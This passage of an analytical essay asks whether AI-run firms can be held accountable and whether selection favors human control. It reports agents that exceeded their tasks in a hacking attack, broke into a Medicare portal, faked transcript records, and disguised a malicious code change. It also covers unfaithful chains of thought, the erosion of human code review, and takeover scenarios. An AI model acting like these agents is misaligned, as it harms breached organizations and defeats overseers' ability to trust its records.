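- It has a record, so someone can reconstruct which documents, rules and decisions led to the rejection. This is the 1984 sense.
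- It can give a true explanation, so someone can find out what really caused the rejection.
- Someone is answerable, meaning that a person or company has to put things right if the rejection was wrong.

An organization can have one of these without the others. A market trader who keeps no books is still answerable, because a customer can sue him. A government department may keep complete files and pay nothing for its mistakes.

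### Records

An AI-run firm could keep far more detailed records of its decisions than a firm staffed by people. People usually write a short note about a decision after making it, whereas an AI agent's transcript lists every file it opened and every command it ran. The transcript also includes the agent's chain of thought, the text a model writes while working toward an answer.

A break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, shows how useful activity logs can be. An automated intruder entered its systems in July 2026. *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, describes how the company used AI agents to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events. Within hours, it knew the order of events and which credentials the intruder had touched, work that would usually take days. Hugging Face first tried leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked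 the material because it contained real attack commands, so the company had to run a freely available model on its own computers.

Hugging Face could tell from its log what the intruder had done but not which AI model was behind it. The intruder turned out to be about 700 agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks, and only OpenAI had the transcripts that recorded their reasoning.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes an outside attempt to read those transcripts. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI between July 29 and August 16. They published their findings on August 26, 44 days after the attack ended. They could say how the agents had found one another and divided up the work, and what reasons the agents had given for taking part.

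The investigators worked from an incomplete record. For their first two visits they had only about 285 transcripts, and OpenAI added a broader set of 1,196 for the third. To estimate how much was missing, they picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. They concluded that they had a little over 90 percent of the relevant activity. The transcripts did not include times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them. They dated the start of the attack to July 11, while Fortune (2026), relying on Hugging Face, put it at July 9. The dates may refer to different events, such as early probing and the coordinated attack.

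Reading the transcripts was a bigger problem than collecting them, because many were extremely long. The investigators gave most of the analysis to AI agents, using about $400,000 of computing, or roughly $300 per transcript. The agents produced well over a thousand pages, too many for three people to check thoroughly. One agent left out a large amount of data when drafting a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The investigators thought a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but that nobody could have done the work by hand in six days.

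In the other incident, OpenAI had the record but did not notice what was in it. On June 19, Australian time, one of its agents broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance program, while researching medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes what happened next, using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. OpenAI had documented the breach internally by August 12, after reviewing billions of test and training runs. On September 10 it emailed an address meant for security tips from the public. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, saw the email a day and a half later and confirmed the weakness on September 15. The prime minister's office heard on September 19, 92 days after the breach.

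Up to 54 of the 92 days passed before OpenAI found the breach in its own records. OpenAI then waited at least 29 more days. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). The news took the last nine days to pass through the Australian government. People's decisions and office routines therefore account for at least 38 of the 92 days. OpenAI now promises to notify affected organizations immediately (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, 2026).

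Kwon agreed that without the email the breach might never have been discovered. Hugging Face noticed its intruder and then searched its log to answer a specific question. OpenAI had to find an event that nobody had asked about, which is much harder.

An AI-run firm would also find it easier to investigate a complaint than to find errors nobody has reported. Suppose an insurer's AI agents settle 10,000 claims a day and the log of each fills 20 pages. When a customer complains, a clerk reads 20 pages. To look for unreported errors, the clerk has to sample the logs, and at 200 pages a day can check only ten claims. If one claim in a thousand goes wrong, there are ten errors a day, and the clerk comes across one about every 100 days. AI reviewers could read far more, but METR's experience suggests that someone would have to check the reviewers.

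A wide search is also expensive. By October 2026, OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day searching about 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents. Few firms could afford this, but most would have less data to search.

Hannan and Freeman's definition has no time limit. OpenAI eventually reconstructed what its agent had done in the Medicare breach, so by their standard it could account for the breach. The delay matters more to an agency with an open security hole than to an investor who reads a company's accounts once a year.

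### True explanations

A complete transcript can still give the wrong reason for a decision. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic slipped hints about the answer into test questions and looked at cases where the hint had changed a model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which also ran the first version of Anthropic's office shop, mentioned the hint in its chain of thought only about a quarter of the time. In the other cases, its reasoning looked plausible but left out the real cause. People also misreport why they acted, so this does not show that AI systems explain themselves worse than human staff do.

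Some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack tried to falsify the record of their actions. They believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts to check whether they had solved their tasks in the intended way, though OpenAI had not set one up. They found a way to make the transcript show one command while the computer ran another. METR estimated that over 7 percent of the transcripts contained such substitutions. Those it found were all small, obvious tests. It found no agent that had erased its past actions from the record, but it could not rule this out.

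A firm can make its logs harder to falsify by storing them where its agents cannot reach them. This worked in part at OpenAI, where agents could edit the logs inside their own workspace but correctly concluded that these were not the copies that mattered. Storing logs out of reach would not, however, stop an agent from feeding false output into the log as the system writes it.

The chains of thought were still very informative. Agents wrote that the attack was outside their tasks and then joined it anyway. One used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private code repository at Hugging Face, and gave the change an innocuous description. The investigators could see the deception by comparing the description with what the agent did. The AI reviewer that summarized the case did not explicitly mention the deception, and a second AI reviewer judged that the first might have overstated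 the problem. If firms leave AI agents to audit other AI agents, consistent but false accounts may go undetected.

A firm can test an AI system's explanation in a way it cannot test a person's. Suppose an insurer's agent rejects a claim and writes that the customer filed it too late. The insurer can run the same claim 100 times with the late date and 100 times with an earlier one. If the agent rejects it 95 times with the late date and 93 times with the earlier one, lateness was probably not the main reason. A human assessor who remembers the claim cannot decide it afresh 200 times. Because agents vary from run to run, the test measures what usually influences the agent but cannot prove why it rejected the original claim.

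The firm also needs to keep the same model. After the attack, OpenAI deactivated the main model involved, so METR could not query it. A customer may not challenge an insurer's decision until years later, and an insurer that rents its model could not query it if the supplier had withdrawn it by then.

A full explanation would also cover why training produced agents that were willing to do this. METR's August investigation excluded that question. According to The Decoder, METR thinks investigating such causes could take weeks or months, while a narrower investigation could give the public the basic facts sooner. A regulator who wants to know whether an incident will happen again needs the longer investigation.

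### Who has to answer

Courts have held companies responsible for what their AI systems tell people without requiring an accurate explanation of the error. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) describes the Canadian case Moffatt v. Air Canada, in which a chatbot gave a customer wrong information about claiming a bereavement fare. The airline argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own words. The tribunal disagreed and held Air Canada responsible for all the information on its website.

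On June 9, 2026, a regional court in Munich reached a similar result against Google. *You can't blame the AI* (Heaton, 2026) recounts that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, had falsely linked two publishers to scams. Google argued that users know AI can be wrong and can check the sources themselves, but the court treated the summaries as Google's own statements. Higher courts may take a different view.

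Liability did not depend in either case on an employee having approved the words. A company might still face legal consequences even if its chatbot had no authority to promise anything. Mondaq's *Your Chatbot Does Not Need Authority To Create An Obligation* points out that a wrong answer can mislead a customer, cause the company to miss a legal deadline, or oblige it to investigate the error and preserve records.

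Criminal law is harder to apply because it often depends on what somebody knew or intended. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that Australian police did not investigate the Medicare breach because nobody had formally reported a crime. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government is now considering an offense of failing to prevent such harm. Britain already has a similar offense for bribery. Prosecutors can charge a company without proving that its directors wanted the crime, and the company can defend itself by showing that it took adequate precautions.

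Australia may also require companies to report incidents. At the October inquiry, OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged that notifying victims was currently up to them, according to CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. In November, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced that reporting would become mandatory under a bill due in 2027. The recommendation behind this announcement advised the government only to "consider" mandatory reporting, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The government published the review's recommendations but not its findings, so it has not given a full account of the incident either.

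Holding a company liable does little for its victims if it cannot pay. An AI-run firm needs few employees and may own almost nothing, since it can rent its models and computers. If a firm with $50,000 in assets causes a loss of $2 million, the victims recover at most 2.5 percent of their loss from it.

### Which rules require a person in control

The Australian Cyber Security Centre advises the government and large companies to appoint a named executive who is accountable for the risks of their AI use. This advice is not law, and an executive could accept the role without being able to stop the firm's AI agents. From January 1, 2027, businesses in California must try to connect customers with a person within 15 minutes or call them back, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026), but that person need not have any say over the AI system.

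The European Union's AI Act goes much further for the uses it classifies as high-risk, such as hiring, credit scoring, and pricing life and health insurance. Once those rules take effect, developers must design high-risk systems to log events automatically and to let people override their output and stop them. Companies that use the systems must have them overseen by people with the necessary competence, training and authority. An AI-run insurer that settled only car claims would probably fall outside these rules.

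| Measure | Status | Requires records | Requires a liable company | Requires a person in control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Canada and Google rulings | Decided | No | Yes | No |
| Incident reporting in Australia | Bill due in 2027 | Yes, to know what to report | Yes | No |
| Failure-to-prevent offense in Australia | Under consideration | In practice, to prove precautions | Yes | No |
| Australian guidance on a named executive | Advice | No | No | No, only a named person |
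| California customer service rule | From January 2027 | No | Yes | No, only a person customers can reach |
| EU rules for high-risk systems | Not yet in effect | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the EU rules clearly require a person in control. A firm without one could meet every other requirement in the table if it kept good logs, had enough money to pay for its mistakes, hired someone to answer the phone and put an executive's name on a document.

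The EU requirement can also become a formality if a person has the power to stop a system but no good way of knowing when to use it. In the example of the insurer with 10,000 claims a day, an overseer who checked ten of them would know almost nothing about what the system was doing, despite having full authority over it.

### Liability, audit and insurance as selection pressures

In the theory, demands for accountability affect which organizations survive because powerful outsiders refuse to support organizations that can't meet these demands. Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, models this process for firms that use AI. The model uses the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which separates the effects of competition between groups from those of competition within them. In the model, rules such as penalties change what each group gains and therefore which kind of group spreads.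 The model is theoretical and includes no evidence on accountability.

Suppose half of the firms in an industry keep full records and grow by 2 percent a year, while the other half save the expense and grow by 4 percent. After a year, the record keepers' share of the industry falls from 50 to 49.5 percent. If lawsuits then reduce the other firms' growth by five percentage points, because they can't defend themselves without records, those firms shrink by 1 percent a year. Starting again from 50 percent, the record keepers' share would rise to 50.7 percent after a year. Moderate liability is enough to reverse the direction of selection, although the change is slow.

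Audits could work in a similar way if investors or regulators insisted on them, as British investors in American railroads once did. METR had a much weaker position. OpenAI invited it, set the dates for its work, and had the right to remove non-public information from its report. METR took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models, and it stands by its conclusions. But it acknowledges that it did not want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this influenced some judgment calls in drafting the report. Auditors who need an invitation put little pressure on companies that have something to hide. Australia's planned regulator would be able to evaluate AI models independently and impose penalties.

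Insurance may be the most direct pressure on ordinary firms, because many customers and landlords will not deal with an uninsured business. PYMNTS reports that cover for AI errors became available in May 2025 through Lloyd's, the London insurance market, and Armilla, a company that specializes in AI risk.

An insurer has to estimate how often a firm's AI system will make an expensive mistake. Suppose half of all AI-run firms have a 1 percent chance a year of a $1 million claim and the other half have a 5 percent chance. Before the insurer's costs and profit, the fair premiums are $10,000 and $50,000. If the insurer can't tell which firms are safer, it has to charge every firm $30,000. A safer firm that can prove its record with logs saves $20,000 a year. That saving gives firms a reason to keep good records, but it gives them a reason to keep a person in charge only if insurers find that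 firms with one make fewer claims.

Firms that rent the same AI model can fail together, so an insurer that covers 100 of them for $1 million each could owe $100 million in a single year. Because that could bankrupt a small insurer, it might limit its cover for firms that share a model, however good their records are.

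## Whether selection favors firms that keep accountable human control

Insurers, courts and auditors can reward a firm for good records without rewarding it for keeping people in charge. Inertia theory nevertheless contains the parts of an argument that firms under human control should outlive the others:

1. Selection favors firms that can account for their actions.
2. A firm can account for its actions only if named people can direct it, stop it and answer for what it does.
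3. Moving authority from people to AI systems changes a core feature, and changing a core feature raises a firm's risk of death.
4. Firms that keep accountable human control therefore survive more often than firms that give it up.

The premises support the conclusion in two separate ways. Premises 1 and 2 imply that being run by AI would put any firm at a disadvantage, however it began. Premise 3 implies that becoming AI-run is dangerous, which applies only to firms that people used to run. In the terms used in the change studies, the accountability argument is about a content effect, and the argument about change is about a process effect.

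### Does accountability require a person in control?

Premise 1 still has no support from data on death rates. Premise 2 requires more than Hannan and Freeman's definition of accountability does, and an AI-run firm with good logs could meet that definition.

Whether accountability requires a person in control depends on what the law and a firm's audiences demand, which varies by industry. The EU's rules for high-risk AI systems will require human oversight when companies use AI to price health insurance, and patients may insist on a doctor even where the law does not. Few customers of a print shop care whether a person schedules the presses. The argument that selection favors accountable human control may therefore hold for hospitals and health insurers but fail for print shops.

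Even when customers, insurers and regulators want human control, selection may favor firms that only appear to have it. Suppose two lenders each name an executive who answers for their AI's lending decisions, and one also pays ten people $80,000 a year each to check those decisions. If outsiders can't tell the lenders apart, the one without checkers has $800,000 more a year to cut its prices or survive a recession.

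The argument also has the gap that Péli and colleagues' formalization exposed in the original theorem. Even if accountability requires human control, a firm under human control may not be accountable, such as a workshop whose owner decides everything and keeps no books. The argument therefore implies at most that human-run firms have a lower average death rate, and only if AI-run firms have no offsetting advantage, such as lower costs.

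### Is handing authority to AI a core change?

Replacing human managers with software is clearly a core change on the 1984 list, because the core includes authority and the terms of exchange between an organization and its members. A driver who takes orders from a human dispatcher can argue, trade shifts or call in a favor. If software gives the orders, most of these terms change even if the pay stays the same.

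The later definition, based on how many other changes a change sets off, gives a less uniform answer, because the same software could be peripheral in one firm and core in another. An office that lets AI schedule its cleaners may have to change nothing else, but a bank that lets AI approve loans may also have to change its loan officers' pay, complaints procedure, audit rules and reports to regulators.

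The most relevant survival data come from the Silicon Valley start-ups, where changing the employment blueprint roughly tripled a firm's death rate. That estimate was imprecise, and none of those firms handed authority to software.

A firm that starts with AI in charge avoids the disruption of change, because it has no human chain of command to dismantle. It still faces the liability of newness, but under the clock-reset argument, so does an old firm that hands control to AI.

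In the Makeham example from earlier, the protection mostly disappears within ten years. A ten-year-old firm that stays under human control has a death rate of 5.7 percent a year, compared with 20 percent for an old firm that has just converted or a brand-new AI-run firm. Ten years later, the rate is 5.7 percent for the surviving AI-run firms and 5.0 percent for the human-run firm, so the gap has shrunk from 14 percentage points to less than one. The higher death rate after converting therefore protects established human-run firms mainly while their AI-run competitors are young, and it gives a new human-run firm no advantage over a new AI-run one.

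### Authority that moves without a reorganization

Premise 3 also assumes that control of a firm changes through a recognizable reorganization. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a company where part of the authority over its product gradually shifted to software without one.

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of using AI to double output, measured as merged pull requests per engineer, within twelve months. A pull request is a proposed change to a program's code, which usually needs a colleague's approval before it is merged into the product. The officer and colleagues analyzed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

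| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21 | 44 |
| Share that the company labeled as AI-authored | Near zero | About 90% |
| Share that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share that an automated reviewer checked | About 19% | About 84% |

The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer doubled. If the review figures have the same baseline, people reviewed more than twice as many changes as before but controlled a smaller share of the code, because the number of changes that nobody reviewed rose about ninefold. Most of the extra human reviews were approvals without comment.

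The target was for output and did not specify who should approve code. Late in the period, the company began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval, but its reviewers had already fallen behind.

He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change did not rise, and AI-authored changes were no more likely than others to be merged. These measures would miss slower harm, such as code that nobody understands two years later. The company was unusually keen on AI and put no limit on developers' use of it, so the pace of its drift may not be typical.

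Other studies of programmers suggest the same. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public code from 224 organizations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests without signs of AI authorship, and the typical rate for those with such signs was about 8 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted by contributor instead of by pull request, which suggests that a few prolific contributors caused it. Among what the paper calls fleet operators, apparently heavy users of AI agents, the review rate fell from about 50 percent in early 2024 to below 30 percent. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by people together with AI in open-source projects closed without any explicit review.

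The cause seems to be the volume of pull requests. In the survey in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 78 percent of 239 respondents had more pull requests to review after AI-authored ones became common in their projects. Interviews in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) suggest that teams turn to AI reviewers because of the extra volume, rather than that AI reviewers create the problem.

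This kind of drift may let a firm avoid much of the danger of core change, since the software company kept shipping throughout. But the harm could also come later, or in many small amounts. A survival study would have difficulty settling this, because event-history methods need a date for the change and the company's reviewers did not lose control on any single date. They still had formal authority to reject any change they looked at, so a researcher working from organization charts would record the company as unchanged.

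### Inertia can also protect AI control

The theory does not limit inertia to human organizations. If an AI-run insurer performs reliably and keeps good records, selection should favor it, along with whatever makes its structure hard to change. Returning authority to people would then be the core change. An insurer that dismissed its claims assessors five years ago would have to hire and train new ones, and give them the confidence to overrule the system that had been making the decisions.

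Suppose 8 percent of AI-run insurers and 5 percent of human-run insurers fail each year, but an insurer that returns to human control has a 20 percent chance of failing in the year it switches. After five years, 66 percent of the insurers that stayed with AI have survived, against 65 percent of those that switched. The insurers that switched pull ahead in the sixth year. A manager who plans four years ahead would therefore keep the AI, even though human control is safer over a longer period.

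Hannan and colleagues' theorem about closed populations also implies that if a group of AI-run firms differ in how hard they are to reorganize, the survivors will increasingly be the hardest to reorganize. Those firms would also be the hardest to return to human control. New human-run firms could still enter the industry, so this would not lock in AI control across all of it.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, calls this kind of outcome technological lock-in, which can result more from sunk costs, routines and the need to coordinate with others than from a technology's merits. His example is railway gauges. Britain settled its dispute over track widths with an act of Parliament in 1846, and the United States reached a standard partly because the Union won the Civil War.

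Changes to an AI-run firm may be easier to reverse than changes to a railway, but restoring the firm's old instructions doesn't bring back the people who used to do the work.

### Why a higher death rate need not decide the outcome

Suppose human-run firms do survive more often. They could still end up in the minority, as the cooperative banks did in the earlier example when people founded more commercial ones. If foundings and the death rate stay constant, the number of firms of each kind settles at:

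$$\text{number of firms} = \frac{\text{foundings per year}}{\text{yearly death rate}}$$

If 50 human-run firms open each year and 5 percent of existing ones close, their number settles at 50 / 0.05 = 1,000. If 200 AI-run firms open each year and 20 percent of existing ones close, their number also settles at 200 / 0.20 = 1,000. The industry then has equal numbers of each, even though human-run firms last 20 years on average and AI-run firms last 5.

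With these death rates, AI-run firms would eventually outnumber human-run ones if people founded more than four times as many AI-run firms as human-run firms each year. At 300 foundings a year, there would eventually be 1,500 AI-run firms. Founding rates this high are possible if founders can rent a model, copy another firm's instructions and open without recruiting anyone. The number of AI-run firms would also grow quickly. In an industry that starts with 1,000 human-run firms and no AI-run ones, 200 foundings a year would produce about 670 AI-run firms after five years and 890 after ten.

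Human-run firms would decline much more slowly. If would-be founders turned to AI and human-run foundings halved to 25 a year, the number of human-run firms would eventually fall to 500, but about 800 would remain after ten years. Because these firms live so long, yearly counts of them would stay high well after most founders had stopped choosing that form.

Counts of firms also leave out their size. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) argues that the obstacles to unlimited firm growth, such as the difficulty of coordinating and motivating people, seem intrinsic to humans. AI-run firms might escape these limits, and their industries might become concentrated. Suppose each of the 1,000 human-run firms sells $2 million a year, 990 of the AI-run firms sell $1 million each, and the other ten sell $500 million each. AI-run firms then have 75 percent of sales, although they are half of all firms and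 die at four times the rate. The paper's argument is theoretical, and a large AI-run firm could still face other limits, such as liability or regulation.

### The case that competition removes human control

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety predicted the opposite of the argument's conclusion in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He described a hypothetical future in which overseers at first check AI systems' work carefully. After months or years without corrections, companies drop the checks to save money. They then give the systems open-ended goals, access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Companies that resist these changes lose out to their competitors.

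Hendrycks based this on a general account of natural selection, which operates wherever individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. He argued that AI agents will meet all three conditions because companies will use many different agents, developers will build new agents from old ones, and the more useful agents will spread. Some of the features that help an agent spread are harmful. An agent instructed not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one instructed never to break it. An agent deeply embedded in a company's daily operations is harder to switch off.

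Organizational ecology studies selection among firms, whereas Hendrycks describes selection among AI agents, with firms as part of their environment. An agent can therefore spread even if the firms using it fail. In the steady-state example, a model used by all the AI-run firms would gain 200 new customers a year even though each firm lasted only five years on average.

The two theories also disagree about how firms change. Hendrycks expected companies with weaker AI systems to copy those with stronger ones. If core change is as dangerous as Hannan and Freeman thought, many established firms would fail while trying to change, or would not try, and AI control would spread mainly through new firms. The drift at the software company favors Hendrycks, since an established firm gave up much of its checking with no visible crisis. But it did so because there was too much to check, and not, as far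 as the data show, because the AI had earned trust.

His scenario also assumes that AI labor is cheaper and more reliable than people, but the tests cast doubt on its reliability for now, at least on long tasks that nobody checks. His evidence that competition erodes safety comes mainly from the history of AI design. Deep Blue, IBM's 1997 chess program, followed rules that people could inspect, while later, more capable systems taught themselves in ways their makers do not fully understand. This shows that developers accepted less transparency in exchange for performance, but it is not evidence about which firms survive.

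Kulveit, Douglas and four colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion without assuming that AI is selfish. In *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, they argued that people could lose influence step by step as machines become the more competitive choice for labor and decisions. Institutions now stay roughly in line with human interests because people have explicit controls, such as votes and purchases, and because institutions need people to function. AI could weaken both the controls and the need for people.

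If this is right, the demand for accountability that the survival argument relies on could decline. Firms now have to satisfy human customers, workers and voters. Suppose a supplier earns 90 percent of its revenue from people, and half of them refuse to deal with AI-run firms. Becoming AI-run would cost it 45 percent of its revenue. If AI-run firms later became its main customers and people accounted for only 10 percent of its revenue, the same boycott would cost it 5 percent. Premise 2 could therefore be true in many industries today but stop being true later.

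*thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a reply on the Alignment Forum, expresses reservations but agrees that cultures have so far had to keep people economically productive, and that this constraint would disappear once AI made human labor obsolete.

### Replies to the pessimists

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich replied to Hendrycks that evolution can be more or less Darwinian. They argued that the more it is directed by intelligent planners, the less reason there is to expect AI systems to have the traits of wild animals. They compared AI development to domestication, in which breeders choose docile animals, and thought that companies would likewise choose obedient AI systems even in a ruthless market. They accepted that AI systems that reproduced without human supervision could be very dangerous. The dispute has since moved to *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*.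 According to Boudry's *What Does AI Want?*, three biologists and AI scholars warned there about "Evolvable AI", and the journal later published his commentary and their short response.

This reply weakens Hendrycks's claim that AI agents will be selfish more than it weakens his claim that companies will stop supervising them. Managers would probably hand over more authority to an AI that had always been obedient. Docile AI systems could then run an entire firm, with nobody able to answer for its decisions.

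Jedlička objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes disempowerment worse and treat society as a passive onlooker. He expects organized resistance, like that of the English textile workers who broke power looms in 1811 and 1812 or the American screenwriters who went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on AI. People displaced by AI are often skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organize. He concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and he offers his historical cases as illustrations, not forecasts. Resistance may also meet an opposing bloc of workers and businesses whose income depends on AI.

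He also expects different paths in the United States, China and the European Union, because their institutions differ. This fits the ecologists' practice of defining an organizational population by its setting. Selection could favor human-run health insurers in Europe, where the law will require oversight, and AI-run ones in a country without such a law. These populations would be less separate in trades that cross borders easily, since a European translation agency that keeps human editors still competes with AI-run agencies abroad.

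### Organizational ecology applied to AI

Very little work seems to apply organizational ecology directly to AI-run firms, and research in related fields addresses different questions. *A Framework for Understanding AI-Induced Field Change* (2021), for example, uses institutional theory, in which organizations come to resemble one another through copying, shared norms and outside pressure. On that view, AI control could spread because respected firms adopted it, whether or not it helped firms survive.

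The nearest attempt is Harré's extension of the Price equation to firms that use both people and AI agents. It has separate terms for selection between firms, among the people inside a firm, and among its AI agents, and for the influence of people and AI agents on each other. The survival argument concerns only selection between firms, but work can also shift from people to AI within each firm, as it did among the software company's reviewers.

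Suppose people make 60 percent of the decisions in one half of an industry and 40 percent in the other, so the average is 50 percent. If the firms with more human decisions grow by 4 percent a year and the others by 2 percent, the average rises by 0.1 percentage points after a year. If every firm also moves 3 percent of all its decisions from people to AI during that year, the average falls to about 47 percent. To hold it at 50, the firms with more human decisions would have to grow by almost 90 percent that year while the others grew by 2 percent.

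Three points a year may be slow. At the software company, the share of changes that a person reviewed fell 21 points over a 28-month study, or about 9 points a year.
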